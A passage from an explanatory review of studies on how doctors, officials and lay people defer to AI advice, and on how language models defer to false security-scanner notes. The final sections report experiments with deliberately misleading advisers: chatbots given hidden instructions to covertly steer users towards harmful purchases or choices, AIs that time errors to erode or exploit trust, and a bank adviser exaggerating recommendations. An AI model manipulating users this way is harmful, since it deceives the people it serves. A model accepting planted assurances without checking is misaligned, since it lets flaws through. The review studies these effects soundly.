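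A hospital can make this calculation only if it knows how often its system is wrong. Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

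### Moving towards the AI's estimate

Many medical judgments are numerical estimates, and a doctor can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, they were under time pressure for half the images.

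Researchers often measure how far people move with the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. They interpret this as anchoring, but note that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent, so the result doesn't by itself show a bias. The experts' estimates generally became more accurate with the AI.

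The AI influenced the experts more under time pressure, although its estimates were no better. The experts may have anchored on the AI's estimates, or they may have known that their own hurried estimates were worse. Time pressure did reduce their accuracy when they worked alone.

The study also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases where an expert changed a correct estimate after receiving inaccurate advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

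Rates like this are hard to compare between studies because researchers divide by different totals. In the CORA study, physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice. That is 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the decisions in which the physician was right at first and the advice was wrong.

### Hiding advice that may be wrong

Software could prevent some commission errors by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong, an approach called *selective prediction*. A working system would have to decide what to withhold using something like the model's confidence. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used the known diagnoses instead, so that they could study how clinicians react when advice is missing. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones. About 11% of the hidden predictions were right.

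The 259 clinicians treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. When a prediction was hidden from the other group, they saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden, or would have been if it had been used.

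| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Unneeded treatment is the share of absent conditions that clinicians treated, and missed treatment is the share of present conditions they left untreated. Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The researchers say missed treatment may do more harm than unneeded treatment in acute respiratory failure.

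Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The predictions they could still see may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Tiredness could have contributed too, because the cases without AI always came first.

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that when the AI's prediction is hidden, people decide as they would without AI. This result is evidence against that assumption. A system that used confidence to choose which predictions to show would still show some confident but wrong ones, so it would probably prevent fewer commission errors than this one did.

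### Ability and susceptibility

Experience could protect doctors by helping them know the right answer more often, or by making them less likely to give it up when the AI contradicts them. The mammography results don't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody rated the images without the AI's suggestions.

Suppose that, without suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would have rated 40% of the 12 misleading images correctly and very experienced ones 90%. If the suggestions made both groups give up half their right answers, they would score 20% and 45%, almost exactly what the study found. The experienced group would be more skilled but equally susceptible. Suppose instead that both groups would have rated 80% correctly, but the inexperienced gave up 75% of their right answers and the experienced 44%. The results would again be about 20% and 45%, but the gap would be due entirely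 to a difference in susceptibility.

To measure how often faulty advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, researchers need to record each doctor's answer before the advice and count only the cases in which that answer was right. Jabbour and colleagues had a baseline for each group. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, and by 10 points among physicians. This suggests a difference in susceptibility, but the researchers didn't test it statistically.

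Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Reliance is closer to a measure of susceptibility, but it covers good advice as well as bad, so an experienced pathologist who ignores the AI's mistakes may also ignore its corrections.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The source of the advice also mattered little in the aircraft study.

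### From written cases to clinics

Most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A doctor reading a written case can't ask the patient another question or order a test to settle a disagreement with the AI. Written cases are also low-stakes and short, like laboratory experiments, so the losses measured in these trials are a poor guide to how large the losses would be in clinics.

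Direct evidence from clinics is limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually wrote what doctors would have written anyway, so the result doesn't show that doctors would catch a wrong assessment.

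Breast screening provides better evidence on whether AI's gains outweigh its losses. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of having two readers examine each mammogram. If readers had trusted the AI's all-clears too much, more cancers should have appeared between screenings. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Readers may still have followed some of the AI's mistakes, but any resulting losses were smaller than the gains.

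Long-term use of AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, and a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. An hour-long trial couldn't detect such a decline, nor could a hospital that measured only its doctors' performance with the AI.

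## Experiments on confirmation and conformity

Faulty advice that agrees with a doctor doesn't give her the reason to look again that a contradiction would. In the CORA trial, physicians and the system were both wrong in 44 decisions, and the physicians corrected none of them. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call such cases *false confirmation* in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a term they take from Rosenbacke. In Rosenbacke's study, physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors.

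These results don't show how much harm the AI's agreement did, because people who get no advice usually stick to their wrong answers too. To demonstrate confirmation bias, an experiment has to show that people gave the advice more weight because it matched what they already thought.

### Separating confirmation bias from automation bias

Confirmation bias and automation bias favor different answers only when advice contradicts a person's first answer. An experimenter can therefore separate the two by comparing how people respond to wrong advice that agrees with their first answer and to wrong advice that contradicts it.

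Suppose nurses choose between diagnoses A, B and C, and the right one is C. The experimenter randomly divides the nurses who first chose A into three groups. The AI recommends A to one group and B to another, and the third group answers again without advice. Both recommendations are wrong, so if the nurses give more weight to A than to B, it is probably because A matches their first answer.

Researchers need the group without advice to know what nurses would have done anyway. Suppose that 80% of this group stay with A and 10% switch to B. When the AI recommends B, 40% end up choosing B, and when it recommends A, 96% end up choosing A. Recommending B raised its share by 30 percentage points and recommending A raised its share by only 16, but A had much less room to rise. Both recommendations multiplied the odds of the recommended choice by six, from 1:9 to 2:3 for B and from 4:1 to 24:1 for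 A. These nurses are open to bad advice but show no confirmation bias. If only 18% had chosen B when the AI recommended it, the recommendation would have roughly doubled the odds of choosing B, and the difference between that and the sixfold increase for A would be a sign of confirmation bias.

This test is harder to run when a question has only two possible answers. Wrong advice then agrees with everyone who started out wrong and contradicts everyone else. The two groups probably also differ in skill, or in how difficult their cases were.

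Without a suitable comparison, almost any response to advice can look like confirmation bias. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose eight patients from short descriptions, choosing from three options each time. Participants then heard a recorded AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their choice. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after a contradiction and in 1.2% after a confirmation, which the researchers describe as a strong confirmation bias. But anyone who ever takes advice will change their answer more often when the advice contradicts it. If participants had a strong confirmation bias, they should rarely have changed their diagnosis after a contradiction, but they did so almost half the time.

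Their confidence is somewhat better evidence. It rose after a confirmation and barely moved after a contradiction, as if agreement counted for more than disagreement. However, many people who were contradicted had switched diagnoses, so they were rating their confidence in a different one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also didn't count any of the options as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people followed good advice or bad. It made no difference whether the AI's voice was human-like or machine-like.

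### Pathologists who were already wrong

Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in the tumour-cell task described earlier, in which experts made estimates first alone and later with an AI's help. The AI was a real model that made its own mistakes.

The researchers began with estimates that were still more than five points off with the AI's help, and on which the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the expert's first one, the further her final estimate was from the AI's, with a slope of 0.61. As the researchers recognize, this doesn't demonstrate a bias. An expert who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate ends up 61% of the original distance from it, however large that distance was.

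The researchers therefore estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI's figure and to their own first estimate, separately for advice within 15 points of that estimate and for advice further away.

| | Advice close to the first estimate | Advice further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
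| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave more weight to advice that nearly matched their own mistake, as confirmation bias would predict. But the researchers kept only cases in which the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the AI's estimate, which could produce some of this difference. Suppose the true figure is 50%, the expert first says 20%, and the AI says 50%. If she moves to 48%, she is now right and her estimate drops out of the analysis, but if she moves only to 25%, it stays in. The analysis of distant advice therefore includes too many experts who ignored the AI when it was right. Close advice had to be wrong to be included, so experts who followed it stayed in the data, while those who moved away from it to the right answer dropped out.

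A fairer analysis would include every case in which the AI was wrong, whatever the expert's final answer. Even then, giving less weight to advice that is far from one's own estimate isn't always a bias. A pathologist who sees about 20% tumour cells has good reason to suspect that software reporting 90% has counted the wrong cells.

The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it weakened the bias. The slope was 0.65 without a time limit and 0.56 with one. But experts would produce the same slopes if they moved 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate without a time limit and 44% with one, regardless of how far away it was. Since experts generally relied more on the AI when they had to hurry, the fall in the slope is little evidence of a change in confirmation bias.

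### Officials and stereotypes

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term *selective adherence* for when officials follow advice that fits their stereotypes about a group of people and disregard advice that doesn't. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers concluded there was no automation bias. A second experiment gave the same result.

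This null result shows only that people didn't give advice extra weight because it came from an algorithm. They could still have followed bad advice from both sources, which would count as automation bias in the sense used here.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform badly. Again it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had given the advice. This selective use of the advice did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

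Selective adherence could lead to unfair decisions even when the software is fair. Suppose software wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 minority teachers and 100 majority teachers. If officials accept 50 of the predictions about minority teachers and 30 of those about majority teachers, the mistakes harm 20 more minority teachers than majority teachers. An audit of the software alone wouldn't find this disparity, because the software made the same number of mistakes about each group.

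Dutch police officers in *Just like I thought* used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who seemed to follow a recommendation may sometimes have been doing what they would have done anyway. *Just like I thought* points out that officers who use their own judgment could correct a faulty system, but that this also limits how much a fair system could reduce officers' bias.

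### Several AI advisers

A person who consults several AIs may conform to the majority because she takes agreement as evidence (*informational* conformity) or because she feels uncomfortable disagreeing with a group (*normative* conformity). In Asch's classic experiment, people heard everyone around them give the same visibly wrong answer before giving their own, and they conformed in 37% of trials.

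In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether a panel of AIs has a similar effect. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. They answered first, then read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn, and answered again. Each AI was a small statistical model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

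People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, they averaged 73.7% accuracy with advice from three AIs and 70.6% with advice from one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one, and even with three, the typical participant did slightly worse than any of the AIs alone. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were no better than three on any task.

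Unanimity strongly affected whether people changed their minds. The table shows how often people with three advisers gave up their first answer when the majority contradicted it.

| Task | Right majority, unanimous | Right majority, split | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

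On the reoffending and dating tasks, people accepted unanimous wrong advice at least as often as unanimous correct advice. In signal detection terms, unanimity lowered their threshold for accepting advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The figures for unanimous wrong advice are imprecise because such cases were rare.

It was still sensible to follow a unanimous panel more readily. If the AIs' errors were independent, each vote from a 70% reliable AI would multiply the odds in favor of its answer by 7/3, and opposing votes would cancel out. A majority with a margin of *m* votes would then be right with odds of (7/3)^*m* to 1. The next table compares this with how often people switched to the majority after first disagreeing with it.

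| Vote | Majority right, if errors are independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People followed a 4–1 majority less than a 3–0 majority on every task, although the two should be equally reliable. They also followed a 3–2 majority less than a 2–1 majority. They seem to have given a dissenting AI more weight than a simple count would, perhaps because it came with its own explanation. However, these comparisons are between different groups of people, and the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so the AIs' errors were probably not independent. The shared training data could also explain why five AIs helped no more than three.

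Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing users minority views, since a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. But dissent can lead people to reject a majority that is right. On the reoffending task, people who were wrong at first accepted correct advice 68% of the time from a unanimous panel of five, but 35% of the time when one AI dissented. People who were right at first were no more likely to keep their answer. When a person and the majority had disagreed, accuracy fell from 67% to 37%. On the income task it rose from 56% to 75%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

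People in the study gave both kinds of reason for conforming. One wrote that the majority "seemed more correct", and others felt they had to go along with it. In a second study with 88 new participants, the researchers gave the three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice, which suggests that a wish to fit in wasn't the main reason people conformed.

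People can adopt an AI's confidence as well as its answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases: alone, with an AI that stated its confidence, and alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Telling people after each case whether they had been right reduced the effect. People are supposed to use their confidence to judge when to overrule the AI, but confidence they have adopted from the AI is a poor guide to their own ability.

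### Language models that take advice

A language model receives its user's opinions, retrieved documents and the output of other programs as text, and any of these can be wrong. Sycophancy became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too agreeable. In the trial with 70 doctors described earlier, the AI often repeated the doctors' own diagnoses back to them.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) summarize earlier research on how models handle conflicting information. In the ClashEval test, models replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from a retrieved document more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was implausible. Other researchers found that models often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, even if the user's argument is invalid. There is also evidence that models favour documents that agree with what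 they learned in training, which resembles confirmation bias.

In their own experiment, Liu and Gao had language models decide whether computer code had security flaws, with notes from a scanning tool as advice. They took pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. They wrote a program that lists the risky operations in each function and the safety checks that protect them, then falsified some of the notes. A *false assurance* was a note that the flawed function contained the missing check, and a *false alarm* was a note that the repaired function lacked one. A careful reader could refute either by looking at the code. For example, one false assurance cited a line that only ended the function.

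The researchers compared each model's verdicts with those it gave on the same functions when the notes were true. The table gives the results for three models. The qwen-plus version dates from December 2025, and only deepseek-flash generated extended reasoning before answering.

| Model | False assurances: right verdicts lost | False assurances: wrong verdicts corrected | False alarms: right verdicts lost | False alarms: wrong verdicts corrected |
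|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 10 of 62 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 45 | 8 of 22 |
| deepseek-flash | 3 of 72 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 25 | 15 of 42 |
| qwen-plus | 6 of 73 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 21 | 10 of 46 |

False assurances reduced the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 75% to 64%. False alarms made it more accurate, apparently because they prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. The other two models classified most functions as flawed regardless of the notes, so false assurances affected them less. The effect was not reliably smaller, though. On a later set of functions, false assurances reduced the share of flaws that qwen-plus found by 11 percentage points.

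Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models, after writing down their prediction and how they would analyze the results. False assurances reduced the share of flaws found by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. Changes for the other three weren't statistically significant. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 models in the study.

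The models could usually have caught the false assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances, though it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. Some of the gap may remain even when a model verifies the claims, because finding a check in the code is easier than establishing that there is none. In functions with several false claims, deepseek-chat refuted all of them more often when they were alarms than when they were assurances.

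The researchers also considered whether models show a form of confirmation bias by following notes that fit their existing leaning. They rejected this explanation because prompt changes unrelated to the notes' content reversed about as many verdicts. Models, like people, sometimes give a different answer when asked again, so experiments on either need a comparison without advice.

Better instructions didn't reliably help. When assurances were false, presenting them as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain was only eight points and could easily have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note didn't help. The most successful method checked every claim in a separate request and then listed the refuted ones for the model making the decision. In a final test on functions the researchers hadn't used before, this raised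 deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% without reducing it when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant.

### Whether people and models defer for the same reasons

The code experiment closely resembles the breast-screening study in which readers looked less at cancers the AI had missed. In both, the adviser gave the decider a reason not to examine something, and the decider missed a problem. Liu and Gao suggest that people start searching when they are warned of a problem and stop when they are assured there is none. They compare this with people letting an automated aid replace their own checking, but acknowledge that their experiment doesn't prove this explanation.

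People probably check less partly because checking is tiring and takes time. A model doesn't get tired, yet even with extended reasoning, deepseek-flash still disputed 49% of false alarms but only 14% of false assurances. For a model, the amount of work may matter less than which statements it takes as given when reasoning.

Models may instead defer because of how developers train them. Raters compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Its sycophancy would then come partly from the raters' confirmation bias, even though the model has no opinion to protect. Models also learn from text written by people, who usually treat a tool's report as true when they quote it.

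Training on approval can't easily explain the code results by itself. A model that had only learned to agree should accept false alarms as well as false assurances, but most of the models disputed the alarms. Liu and Gao mention that such training may make models especially willing to accept statements that reduce their work. They also note that asking a model to look for security flaws may make warnings stand out more than reassurances.

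An experimenter could test the effect of training by running the same model before and after developers train it on people's preferences. She could also attribute the same note to the user, a scanning tool or a stranger. If the model deferred mainly to please the user, it should accept the note most often when it is attributed to the user. Developers could then reduce the problem by changing how they collect ratings. If the model accepted the note equally often from all three sources, separate checks would be a more promising remedy.

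## Experiments with AI advisers that mislead people

In most of the experiments so far, the AI was wrong because its model failed or because researchers had planted errors at a fixed rate. Someone who controls a hostile adviser can choose which errors it makes, when it makes them and how it justifies them. They may want people to trust wrong advice. For example, a criminal could tamper with a bank's assistant so that it says a fraudulent payment is legitimate. A saboteur may want to destroy trust in correct advice by making a hospital's software fail so obviously that doctors stop using it. A company may want its chatbot to steer customers towards the products that earn the company the most.

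### Winning trust for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted an AI's answers to 40 exam-style questions. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and each came with a short explanation written by a language model. The researchers varied the explanation's reasoning (such as an analogy or a series of steps), its evidence (such as citations or equations), its tone and its visual emphasis. They discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy.

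Participants also said what each rating was based on. The table gives average trust for the two most common reasons and for some types of question.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
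| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. But people who recognize a wrong answer will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, so their ratings aren't counted in this group. Across all ratings, trust was still only about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers.

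The most persuasive explanations resembled ordinary expert writing. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The study's ranking of particular combinations is less reliable because each of the 126 combinations received only about 49 ratings when the answer was wrong.

The study can't show how much trust the framing added, because it mainly compares wrong answers with right ones. An honest AI that made the same mistakes and explained them in its usual style might have earned nearly as much trust. In medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. If they simply couldn't spot the errors, they should have trusted both equally, so the wrong answers may have had more persuasive explanations or differed in some other way.

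The study also measured only stated trust. Participants never had to answer the questions themselves, so nobody knows how many of the wrong answers they would have accepted. A rating of 4.5 is just above the middle of the scale, and someone who gives it might accept the answer or look it up.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured whether people changed their answers after discussing them with a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers assigned the chatbot an answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to test how the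 chatbot's record in the first four affected its influence.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, respectively, and the researchers describe the two chatbots as equally persuasive. People generally trusted the chatbot from the start and lost trust only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

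The choice of questions may partly explain the result when people got no feedback. Of the first four questions, each person had already answered two confidently and correctly and two confidently and incorrectly. A chatbot that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each contradicted her twice. In daily life, most people's confident answers are probably right more than half the time, so a chatbot that was always wrong would contradict them more often than a good one would, and they might notice.

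Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but people in the rating study trusted flattering explanations less. Flattery may work better in conversation than in a written explanation. But Jones and colleagues didn't control when the chatbot flattered people, so it may have flattered those who were already starting to agree.

### Destroying trust in right advice

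An attacker can do harm even if nobody believes the AI's errors, by deliberately causing algorithm aversion. If a few obvious failures led Shah, the doctor in the earlier example, to ignore the AI, her accuracy would fall from 88.6% to 75%, even though the attacker had stopped tampering with it.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested whether the timing of errors matters. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI that was normally 96% accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the AI gave the wrong species. For some participants, they chose the five at random. For others, they chose photographs that people were likely to feel sure about, which they predicted from how much an earlier group had agreed. Everyone then identified ten more birds,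 and the AI was right about all of them.

People who had seen the AI fail on birds they felt sure about agreed with it less often afterwards. The idea is that a person who is certain she sees a gull knows the AI is wrong when it labels the bird a sparrow, but if she is unsure, she may think the mistake is her own.

Timing had a small effect on agreement, accounting for about 2% of the variation. The difference in reported trust could have been due to chance. Timing also didn't significantly affect how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, a more direct measure of reliance. Every group saw five errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the errors reduced trust overall.

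Lu and colleagues then designed a program that decides when an attack is worthwhile. It treats the user's trust as a hidden state that can change after each case, depending on how sure she was and whether the attacker made the AI fail. The program estimates this state from whether she keeps accepting the AI's advice. It then weighs how much another error is expected to reduce her reliance on the AI against the drawbacks of causing it, including the risk of discovery.

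The researchers tested this program only on simulated users. When each attack carried a moderate penalty, the program got better results for the attacker than attacking always, never, at random or whenever the user was likely to feel sure. It had an advantage in the first test because the simulated users followed the same kind of model that the program used to predict them. It also did better in a second test with two different types of user that the researchers had designed.

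Later work has looked at attackers who want people to act on wrong advice and so need to keep some of their trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that such attacks are self-limiting, because users who notice errors stop following the AI. In their simulations, attacking more often was not necessarily more effective. They also searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people using the AI.

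Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested this kind of attack on 25 teams of three students. In each of 25 trivia rounds, each student divided points among the team and an AI according to how much she trusted their answers. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer. For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. After that, a program used a model of the team's trust to decide when the AI should answer wrongly. In those cases, the AI copied the most accurate student's answer if it was wrong, so the AI's error seemed to confirm hers.

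The attacks lowered the teams' scores, even though students gave the AI fewer points as its failures accumulated. A version that learned its model of trust from data did more harm than one based on psychological theory. The researchers measured the harm by comparing scores before and after the attacks began, but any AI that became less accurate after ten rounds would also have lowered the scores. To find out how much the timing of the errors added to the harm, they would need to compare these teams with others whose AI made as many errors at random.

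### Steering choices towards the adviser's owner

A customer who asks a chatbot which product to buy may have no correct answer to check its advice against. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. One was neutral. The other two had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and one of them also had a list of established manipulation tactics.

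Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with hidden subscription costs or a plan to avoid the problem. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often their preference changed.

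| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial moves, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden goal. The hidden goal increased harmful moves by roughly 27 to 33 percentage points in the financial situations, depending on which figures are right, and by about 30 points in the emotional ones.

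Few people appeared to notice the manipulation. In the financial situations, 87% found the chatbot with the simple hidden goal helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though more may have had suspicions, since the researchers didn't ask about this directly. When the chatbot also had a list of tactics, 29% did. The tactics therefore seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice but not more effective.

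Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. But even the simpler chatbot was told to influence people covertly and consider their vulnerabilities, and it had their personality scores. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot with an ordinary sales target would do the same. Real buyers might also be more careful than the participants, who spent no money and couldn't look up reviews because the products were fictional and unbranded.

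### When the user has a second adviser

A customer who doubts a bank's recommendation can ask her own AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how an adviser would respond to this. In the model, the customer forms a weighted average of her own judgment and the advice she gets. The adviser can predict what her personal AI will recommend but may not know whether she will consult it.

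Suppose a client plans to invest £10,000, her personal AI would also recommend £10,000, and the bank wants her to invest £20,000. She averages her own figure with the recommendations she receives, giving each equal weight. If she never consults her AI, the bank can get her to invest £20,000 by recommending £30,000. If she always consults it, the AI's advice doesn't protect her, because the bank can predict that advice and recommend £40,000, which again brings the average to £20,000.

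The bank can't get exactly what it wants if it doesn't know whether she will consult her AI. If there is a 50% chance that she will, its best recommendation is about £33,100. She then invests about £17,700 if she asks her AI and £21,500 if she doesn't. The second opinion helps clients who use it, but it also leads the bank to exaggerate more, which leaves other clients worse off.

In general, the adviser's average squared miss is

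*p*(1 − *p*)*t*² / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*] × (*r* − *s*)²

In this formula, *p* is the chance that she consults her AI, *r* is the adviser's target, *s* is the personal AI's recommendation, and *t* is the weight of the personal AI relative to everything else, which is one half in the example. The miss is largest when she consults her AI 60% of the time, but is typically only about £2,000 even then. The bank would miss by more if the personal AI were less predictable.

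In the model, extreme advice doesn't make the client suspicious. A real client who expected to invest £10,000 might stop listening to a bank that recommended £40,000. If so, her second opinion would protect her by showing how far the bank's figure was from everyone else's.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people on a university course. When participants saw advice labelled as coming from an organization's AI and from a personal AI, their final forecasts gave 35% of the weight to their own first estimate, 37% to the organization's AI and 28% to the personal AI. In other rounds, they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 did not get it in any of these rounds.

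The researchers also tested advice that deliberately offset the personal AI's error. With this advice, the average error of final forecasts fell from 30.3 to 24.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice was meant to make forecasts more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how well a dishonest adviser could use the same method.

### Hostile errors and honest ones

The experiment with hidden goals has the best comparison because it included a neutral chatbot that gave well-meant advice. Even with that chatbot, people moved to a harmful option in 28% or 36% of financial decisions, roughly half the rate with the hidden-goal chatbot. So not every bad choice after talking to a manipulative chatbot is the result of manipulation.

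In the bird experiment, the group with randomly timed errors came closest to having an honest but faulty AI. Deliberate timing did only slightly more harm than random timing. But honest errors are probably harder to spot than random ones, so the difference between a saboteur's errors and honest ones could be larger than this experiment suggests.

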